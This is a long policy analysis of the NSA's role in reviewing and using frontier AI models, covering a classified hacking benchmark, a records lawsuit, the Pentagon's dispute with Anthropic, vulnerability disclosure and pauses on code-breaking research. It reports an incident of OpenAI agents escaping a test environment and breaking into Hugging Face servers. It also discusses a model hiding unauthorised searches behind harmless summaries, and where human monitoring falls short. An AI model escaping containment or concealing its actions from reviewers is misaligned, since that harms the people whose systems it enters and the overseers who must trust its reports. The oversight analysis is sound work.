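The NSA tracks foreign hackers as part of its job, so it has a better idea than a civilian tester of what they can already do. Officials need that knowledge, much of which is classified, to set a sensible threshold for model capabilities. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from a model that writes convincing phishing emails, but it might gain a great deal from one that quickly finds a way into a well-defended network.

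The agency also has staff with security clearances and buildings designed to protect secrets, which would be useful if a developer handed over a copy of an unreleased model. Few people can test such models well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that this talent will be the scarcest resource for any oversight body, because so much of it has moved to private companies. The shortage is a reason to use the experts the NSA already has, but it also means the agency may struggle to hire more.

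Publishing the benchmark would make it less useful. Developers could train on its tasks, and a company that wanted to avoid review could aim for a score just below the threshold. If the tasks use unfixed software flaws, publishing them would also help criminals.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. The UK's institute describes its simulated networks, the number of attempts it allows and its results without giving away the solutions. The NSA could do something similar, or at least explain how it accounts for luck and different computing budgets.

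### The case against the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right technical knowledge can catch errors. She somewhat overstates the director's formal power if the NSA, the Treasury and CISA set the threshold together. But all three are part of the government, so her point about outside validation still holds.

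Testing errors are quite likely. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and test results often have unreported uncertainty. Even the number of attempts a model gets can determine the result. If the agency chose a poor testing rule, a developer might suspect a mistake without being able to identify it.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the review with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, agencies publish at least some criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and independent experts can examine. The administration can fairly reply that AI developers, unlike drug companies, don't need approval to sell their products, and that publishing details of model tests could help hackers in a way that publishing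 a drug trial doesn't. But the events of June make it doubtful that developers feel free to refuse the review, which weakens the first argument.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because it spies by exploiting software flaws and a model that is very good at finding them is useful to it. When the director finds that such a model is covered, the government can ask for up to 30 days of access before almost anyone else gets it. The director's own agency may therefore benefit from the finding. There is no public evidence that this has influenced a decision, but the benchmark is secret, so outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it had.

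### Could outsiders check the tests?

Liu's proposal, published on 9 October, would keep the benchmark classified but bring in independent assessors. The Defense Department would choose them from the federally funded research and development centers, non-profit or university-run organizations that do long-term work for the government. She names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

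These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorize cloud services for government use.

The centers would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. Liu sees their existing relationships with the agencies that build the benchmark as an advantage, and they do help with speed. But a center that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell a Pentagon agency that its test is wrong. Requiring assessors to send their findings to Congress or CAISI as well would reduce that problem.

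Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time but considers the delay manageable. That seems right for the testing itself, since the UK's institute ran its hardest simulated network in four days. The delay would probably come earlier, while officials decide whether the order covers a model, because the order sets no time limit on that stage. An assessor who added ten days to that stage would move the public release of the invented model Heron from 11 to 21 November. Two teams working at the same time could avoid most of that delay. Assessors could also check the benchmark between reviews, which would find many of the same errors without delaying any model.

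Under the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model and what it would have to show. The government could publish these criteria without naming any partner or revealing anything about the benchmark.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests another compromise, based on export rules for computer hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could keep the hacking tests secret but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so developers would know when to expect a review. The screen would sometimes be wrong, especially for small models unusually good at hacking, but developers could plan around it.

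Congress could also change who takes part. Bill text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) in July would create a board with members chosen by the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, among others. The board would also include outside experts, including people who build tests for AI models and technical specialists with no ties to developers.

### Which parts are secret, and why?

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the August framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners. Axios pointed this out when the White House finished the framework. Officials still treated it as private, and one told reporters that the White House did not have to "broadcast" it "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

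Forlini reported that Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Making voluntary rules secret is a problem because the main punishment for breaking them is likely to be bad publicity, and the public can't notice a breach without knowing what the company promised.

The White House says parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. That is a good reason to protect the benchmark, and it could also justify removing details from the framework, such as where officials store a model. But it isn't a reason to keep developers outside the meetings from reading how to request a review.

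On 9 September, 28 organizations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported their letter, which ARI posted. The signatories accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress is working on its own AI rules.

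Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which led the coalition with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had made a similar case in August. Its *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared AI developers with banks. Auditors outside a bank need to know what counts as a violation, and customers need to know that someone holds the bank to a strong standard.

The coalition also argued that secrecy helps the largest developers, a claim central to Stan's report on the letter. Some evidence supports this claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. According to Campus Technology, which cites Politico, the three companies asked to keep running A/B tests, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, without government interference during development. The White House agreed. Smaller companies had no comparable chance to ask for changes.

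Officials still acted reasonably in consulting the three companies whose models were most likely to need a review. A small developer with no covered model loses little by not knowing how the government will store one, but it is hurt more if its customers start to prefer models that the government has examined, or if a competitor becomes a trusted partner under criteria the developer has never seen. Publishing the framework would solve much of this problem with little harm to security.

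### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its freedom-of-information request to four agencies in August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued that office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau in the federal court in Washington. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for the records before 30 September.

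Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that companies were releasing new models so quickly that information about the review could be out of date within weeks. It also contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' work. Protect Democracy argues that outside experts can't tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure.

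The group also distrusts this administration in particular. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using regulation to play companies off against each other and of retaliating against AI developers. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The suit doesn't prove that any corruption took place, but the argument about mistakes doesn't depend on corruption.

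The group narrowed its request on 15 September, after the science office released its heavily redacted pages. It now asked for the framework's text, the terms given to companies that join GOLD EAGLE (the government's clearinghouse for software flaws), the documents identifying trusted partners, and records on the legal authority for both programs.

The government answered by letter on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index of 30 records, which total 60 pages and were all withheld in full.

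| Records | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

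The messages are the most informative part of the index. They identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release, and the government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The latest is from mid-September, which is good evidence that they were still approving partners after finishing it.

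The government has a reasonable argument for withholding those names. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest both spies and the developers' competitors. That argument doesn't justify withholding the criteria for choosing the organizations.

Its case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The letter says disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But the national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. It isn't clear when, or whether, anyone classified it. The claim about internal deliberations is also hard to apply to a finished document that officials had gone through with companies. A judge could accept that some passages are sensitive but doubt that all seven pages are.

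The government cites the draft order as the record on its legal authority. It is dated three days after Trump cancelled the first signing and, according to the index, includes discussion between Cairncross's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Private legal advice is normally protected, so this may be the hardest record for Protect Democracy to obtain. The government could still explain its legal basis publicly without releasing the advice.

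Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Even if a judge orders the government to release the framework, the benchmark and threshold will stay secret, because Protect Democracy did not ask for them and did not sue the NSA.

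## What may the NSA do with the models it obtains?

The NSA may use a commercial model for almost anything that the law and its agreement with the developer allow, including hacking foreign networks. Most public information about how the NSA actually uses these models concerns Anthropic's Mythos family and comes from unnamed officials.

### Reported uses

The first detailed account came from officials who told Bloomberg in the spring that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products and comparing it with the agency's other tools. The model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency, according to *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026). The officials did not say which flaws Mythos found or whether the NSA already knew about them, so it's hard to tell how much the model added.

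The New York Times published a fuller account on 16 August, eleven days before Kosiba's panel. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks. They also described work on networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but summaries of the article differ on what that work involved. DiMolfetta wrote that the NSA was testing how well the model could find weaknesses in those networks. Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian summary, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, that the agency was looking for the weaknesses themselves. The difference may be small in practice, because a realistic test on a foreign network would probably reveal something useful for breaking into it.

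Semafor noted a Financial Times report that went further, saying the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking. Tom's Hardware added that a handful of Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and customize the model. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the NSA has explored Mythos as an offensive tool, but much less evidence that it has used the model to break into a particular foreign network.

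The NSA has spoken openly about using AI to search the data it collects. David Imbordino, head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that he expected analysts to finish some tasks much faster than the days or weeks those tasks take now. This is the best-sourced of the uses because it comes from a named NSA official, but he was mostly describing plans and did not name a model.

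### Does the NSA have to report the flaws it finds?

Suppose a model finds a flaw in Windows. The NSA can tell Microsoft, which will fix the flaw for everyone, including the foreign governments the agency spies on. Or it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it, which leaves American users exposed if someone else finds it.

The NSA has both reported software flaws and exploited them. In January 2020 it reported a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates. It had reportedly exploited a different Windows flaw for years before outsiders obtained and published its attack code, which other hackers used in the WannaCry attack of 2017.

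The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a new, publicly unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from several intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying and how likely others are to discover it. The NSA acts as the board's secretariat, although it often has a strong interest in the outcome.

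The 2017 rules have no special category for flaws found by AI. They seem to apply however an agency finds a flaw, so the NSA should submit a flaw found by Mythos like any other. The June memorandum does not mention the process, and press accounts of the August framework describe no rule for flaws that officials find while reviewing a model.

Such discoveries could be common if officials test a model on real products, as Irregular does, because each success may reveal a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about. Under the 2017 rules, nondisclosure agreements with private companies can also restrict what the government releases. A developer's terms for the review could therefore affect who learns of a flaw, though most developers would have little reason to stop another company from fixing its product.

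AI strengthens the case for reporting flaws. According to Antipov, officials in Washington think China may be about six months behind the United States in developing the most powerful models. If they are right, a Chinese model might find the same flaw about six months after an American one does. The NSA would then have less time to exploit it in secret, and American users would face a greater risk. But an agency could also hurry to exploit the flaw while it still can, instead of reporting it.

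The number of flaws is another problem. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. A board used to that volume would struggle if a model found hundreds a month, and nobody would repair the flaws while they awaited a decision.

### Surveillance law and the June directives

The main limits on the NSA's surveillance apply whatever tools it uses. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it generally needs a court order to target an American's communications. It can target foreigners abroad much more freely, and it inevitably collects some messages that Americans exchange with them. Separate rules restrict how analysts search, keep and share those messages, and these rules still apply when an analyst uses a model to do the search.

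The law gives less protection to data that the NSA can obtain without a court order. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the agency acknowledged buying records of domestic internet traffic. These records show which computers connected to each other, but not what people wrote. A model could combine huge numbers of them with other data much more cheaply than human analysts could. Anthropic similarly wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

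The June memorandum does little to close this gap. Its accountability clause forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". But the clause doesn't restrict surveillance that is already lawful, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

EPIC criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The Biden-era memorandum it replaced came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objected that the new memorandum has no such framework. It also objected to a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because the law protects many noncitizens too.

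The memorandum's text addresses the point about citizens fairly well. The same clause requires agencies to respect constitutional protections, and another section requires them to follow applicable law. A presidential memorandum also can't take away rights that a statute gives to permanent residents.

EPIC's claim about the missing framework is better supported. The White House text orders a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, including reporting requirements, and asks officials to keep it close to the rules for other government systems where appropriate. But it doesn't require the policy to ban any particular use or restore the old safeguards.

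The June order's limits on confidentiality and use apply only to models that developers share for review. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use such a model for spying during the 30 days.

### How much can human checks achieve?

Kosiba told the Bethesda panel that the NSA's use of AI "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that it complies with the law. Human checking is realistic for a single intelligence report. It can also work well for software flaws, because a second person can run the attack code to see whether it works.

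Checking is much harder when a model sorts through large collections of data. Imbordino said that "volume has always been a problem" for the NSA, which is why the agency wants AI to do more of the sorting. If a model flagged 10,000 items a day and a person needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all once would take about 104 people working eight-hour days, and checking them all three times would take more than 300.

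The NSA could check a sample instead of every item, but the sample would miss most rare violations. If a model produced 10,000 items in a day and one in 1,000 broke the rules, there would be about ten violations, and a random sample of 100 items would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

Repeated checks also help less when the reviewers all read the same summary from a model, because they are likely to miss the same things. Three reviewers who each missed 20% of violations would together miss less than 1% if their errors were independent, but shared errors would raise that figure.

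Reviewers who see only a model's answers will miss some mistakes. The model might discard an important message, or search Americans' communications without authority and then write a summary that looks harmless. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". To catch such searches, the NSA would need to log the model's searches as well as check its answers. Software that blocks forbidden searches in advance would be better still.

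The timing of human review matters even more when a model is hacking, because it can take many steps before anyone reads its report, and a later review can't undo a break-in. A person should therefore approve the target and the permitted actions before the model starts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented contract limit on surveillance of Americans comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The NSA's reported hacking work would not break those terms, though it is unclear whether the terms cover the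 agency's use of Mythos.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them too. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

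Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that a company that wanted to limit military operations might disable or secretly change a model during a war. Officials can't fully understand a model by inspecting it, and at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this concern applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude itself was no riskier than the others, so the Pentagon's case against Anthropic depended mainly on whether it could trust the company.

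Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | 2010 law on defense purchasing | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
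| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court | 2018 law on supply chain security | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | 2010 law on defense purchasing | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | 2018 law on supply chain security | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The August ruling came on the same day as Kosiba's panel. The judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government. The evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which a Pentagon under secretary told the company "I think we are very close here". The judge also asked why the government would want to work with Anthropic on Mythos if it really thought the company might sabotage its products.

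The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it described Anthropic's likely losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

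On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He based this on a fairly small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

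The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. But the NSA has what DiMolfetta calls "carveouts" for Anthropic's models. According to Antipov, a former senior official told the Times that giving up Mythos would amount to disarming unilaterally. The Air Force has hesitated too. In July it told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but a month later it said they could leave them in place for now.

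The June memorandum may be one basis for such exceptions. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing. Agency heads must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Nobody has said publicly that the NSA has a waiver, and the agency began using Mythos before the memorandum existed.

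The NSA's exception makes the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic less convincing, though it doesn't disprove them. The agency could be running Mythos on isolated computers, where a faulty or altered model would do less damage than in a weapons system.

### Could a vendor switch off a model the NSA relies on?

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on. The Pentagon already seems to have had most of this protection for Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon or its contractor has deployed it. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's questions, and any update requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon can test before using. The NSA wouldn't have the same protection if it used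 a model through a developer's own service.

It is less clear whether the rule also forbids contract terms such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing that ban, so it can't really "disable" anything. But officials could argue that a contract term still lets a company "prevent use of" a model. The memorandum would then extend the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" to every national security agency, and a developer that kept refusing could lose its contracts. The narrower reading, which allows such contract terms, fits the word "capability" better, but the broader one is plausible because Trump signed the memorandum only three months after the dispute with Anthropic.

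Neither reading would have helped the NSA analysts who lost access to Mythos 5 in June, because the government's own export controls caused the loss. The rule also doesn't require a developer to sell the NSA its next model. The agency could keep running its old copy, but that copy would soon be much weaker than the newest models available to others.

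## What else has the NSA asked of AI developers?

Besides testing and using their models, the NSA deals with AI developers over foreign spying, software flaws and research on breaking codes. The June directives provide for the work on spying and software flaws. The dealings over code-breaking research became public only in December 2026, mostly through unnamed sources, and none of the reports identifies a law that would let the agency require what it reportedly wants.

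### Protection from copying and spying

In distillation, one AI model learns from the outputs of another. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) describes this as a "teacher" training a "student". A developer can therefore lose much of a model's value without anyone breaking into its computers. The student may also pick up the teacher's skills without its safeguards, which is a security problem if one of those skills is hacking.

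Distillation is also an ordinary way for a developer to make a cheaper version of its own model. The dispute is over competitors who distill a developer's model in breach of its terms of service. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sharing helps because someone who spreads questions across three companies may look like a normal customer to each.

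On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a public advisory accusing China-based AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American ones. The agencies didn't need special authority to publish it, and it doesn't oblige developers to do anything. It came 25 days before the June memorandum's deadline for forming security partnerships with developers, so it may have been an early result of that work.

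Both sides could gain from such a partnership. A developer can see an account's questions and payment details, which an intelligence agency can't, but may not know who is behind the account. The agency may know which foreign organizations to look for. But a developer that shares account data to catch foreign copiers could also give the NSA information about its ordinary customers.

On 8 December the NSA confirmed that it was working with developers against foreign spies. It wrote in a statement that foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This threat is much broader than distillation, since a spy could also recruit an employee or steal an unpublished method.

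The statement is good evidence that the cooperation exists, because the agency made it on the record. But the quoted passages do not name any companies or describe what the NSA does for them. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report, interprets the statement as a reply to news stories about cryptography research. The NSA therefore had a reason to emphasize the part of the relationship developers were most likely to welcome.

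### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The June order also gives the NSA a role in getting software repaired. Section 2(d), as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

Suppose three companies use their models to search the same widely used program for flaws. The order's list of tasks suggests that the clearinghouse would handle the results roughly as follows:

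1. It coordinates the searches, so that the companies don't all examine the same code or get in each other's way.
2. It confirms which of the reported flaws are real. It is also supposed to discover flaws itself.
3. It decides which repairs are most urgent and coordinates them with whoever maintains the program.
4. It helps distribute the patches to the people who run the software.

The third step could easily become the bottleneck. If each company reported 400 flaws, the clearinghouse would start with 1,200 reports. If half were duplicates and a quarter of the rest were false alarms, 450 real flaws would remain. A small team repairing ten a week would need 45 weeks, so the order of repairs would matter a lot.

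Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse cannot force a company to write a patch or a hospital to install one. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but most of the software at risk is outside those agencies.

The clearinghouse now has a name, GOLD EAGLE, and Protect Democracy is seeking the terms for companies that join it. This suggests that the government has set it up, but doesn't show that it works. The best measure of success would be how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems install patches. The number of flaws found is a poor measure because it could rise sharply without making hospitals and banks any safer.

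Companies may also worry about reporting a flaw to the NSA before a patch exists. The order directs the clearinghouse to get flaws repaired but has no rule for flaws the NSA would prefer to exploit. The Treasury's leadership offers some protection, since the department has a strong interest in keeping banks secure. A written promise that the NSA would not use reported flaws for spying would probably do more to encourage companies to take part.

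### Why did officials become worried about encryption?

Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on very hard mathematical problems. Someone who finds a shortcut to solving them might be able to read secret messages or forge digital signatures, even if the software has no mistakes. Governments and companies are replacing older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

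Two sets of AI discoveries raised concern at about the same time. The first came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newer, post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The papers included a quantum algorithm for attacking the underlying problems, but Anthropic stressed that the work was theoretical, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

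Officials were more worried about unpublished discoveries concerning encryption already in use. Anthropic (2026) posted a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, saying that the companies' researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and were keeping their methods secret. They also said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Faisal adds that two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the weaknesses did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, online banking and email.

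On 2 December, the NSA (2026) cited the companies' disclosures when it urged operators of national security systems to replace their encryption faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat. But the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, and that some devices have encryption built into hardware that is difficult or impossible to update. Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought their own deadlines forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

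### What did the NSA ask the companies to do?

The government's response went beyond its public warning. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) gives the order in which the rest was reported. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The New York Times then reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such work. On 6 December, Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), and Reuters described a set of proposed rules in a report that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

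The table separates what the companies have confirmed from what unnamed people told reporters.

| Request or proposal | Companies | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consult the government on what to disclose and when | Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed in their joint statement, though not as an NSA request |
| Pause research on breaking codes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Unnamed sources, in VandeHei and Geo News |
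| Limit further research to a small team that coordinates with the NSA | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unnamed sources in The New York Times, summarized by Faisal |
| Require security clearances for sensitive work | AI companies, not all named | Two unnamed sources, in Geo News |
| Give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results | AI companies, not all named | The same two sources |
| Stop commercial users from finding weaknesses in encryption | AI companies, not all named | The same two sources |

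The pause is the best supported of the unconfirmed requests, because three news organizations reported it, although they may have shared some sources. Their accounts differ. VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration and found it unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters' sources attributed it to the NSA and said all three companies had stopped.

The reported start of the pause also varies. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, while Google's work nearly stopped in November. According to Faisal, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been acting on the NSA's request, his own concerns or both.

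Anthropic published its lattice papers during its reported pause. The company may have finished the research before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in use. Either way, the request does not seem to have stopped all of Anthropic's publishing related to code-breaking.

### On what authority?

An agency can generally ask a company for something without special powers, but it needs them to punish a refusal. The NSA has authority over the security of the government's most sensitive systems, which helps explain why it addressed its 2 December advice to their operators. That authority does not obviously extend to what a private mathematician may study.

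The June directives don't clearly give the government authority to make the NSA's proposals mandatory. The order's review applies to models that developers choose to submit, and the memorandum's security partnerships are for willing companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Reuters noted that the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography. Commerce had already used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, so developers would have reason to take even informal requests seriously.

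### How did the companies and the NSA respond?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given the clearest public support for government control. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine "who sees what when". He defended the government's right to make such decisions but did not directly confirm that the NSA had asked for a pause.

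Anthropic and OpenAI sound less enthusiastic in their joint statement. They say they consulted closely with officials but emphasized the need to move "responsibly and quickly". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies don't mention a pause, but their use of that argument strongly suggests that someone had proposed one.

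Both companies are nevertheless adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which is close to one of the reported proposals. Dominican Republic Post's *US surveillance agency pledges to work with AI firms against foreign actors* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article, reports that Anthropic expects its new safeguards to block some legitimate work by mistake and plans to refine them. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

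In a statement on 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described this as pushing back on the reports of a pause. But as DiMolfetta noted, the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An official who regarded code-breaking as a small part of AI could honestly make that statement after asking for such a pause. The NSA therefore denied a broad slowdown but did not deny the narrower reports.

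### Does a request to pause research amount to licensing?

The June order's clause against licensing covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". A request to stop one kind of mathematical research doesn't require anyone to get permission for a model, so it doesn't conflict with the clause's wording. The clause also doesn't change officials' powers under other laws.

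The reported rules would be much harder to reconcile with the policy behind the clause. A security clearance is a form of government permission, and a mandatory first look at results would resemble preclearance, though of mathematics rather than models. Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees doing sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would impose the strictest limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when Washington tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

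VandeHei claims more broadly that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" in something like "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, it conflicts with the White House's insistence in July that companies need no permission to release a model. The claim deserves less weight than the reports of a pause, because VandeHei does not name the models or the people who described the rejections, and the two Anthropic models that the government forced offline in June could account for part of it.

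The best argument for asking companies to pause is that broken encryption takes years to replace. Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows with one update, but a weakness in a common encryption method could affect products from thousands of companies. New encryption also can't protect messages that foreign spies have already recorded. Those messages stay secret only until someone breaks the old encryption, so even a few months' delay has some value. An informal request is quick to make and easy to withdraw, whereas a law might pass too late to help.

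Officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. This concern is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for better security than for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted access to their findings. Someone who stole the model itself could ask it the same questions, whether or not the company's researchers had stopped.

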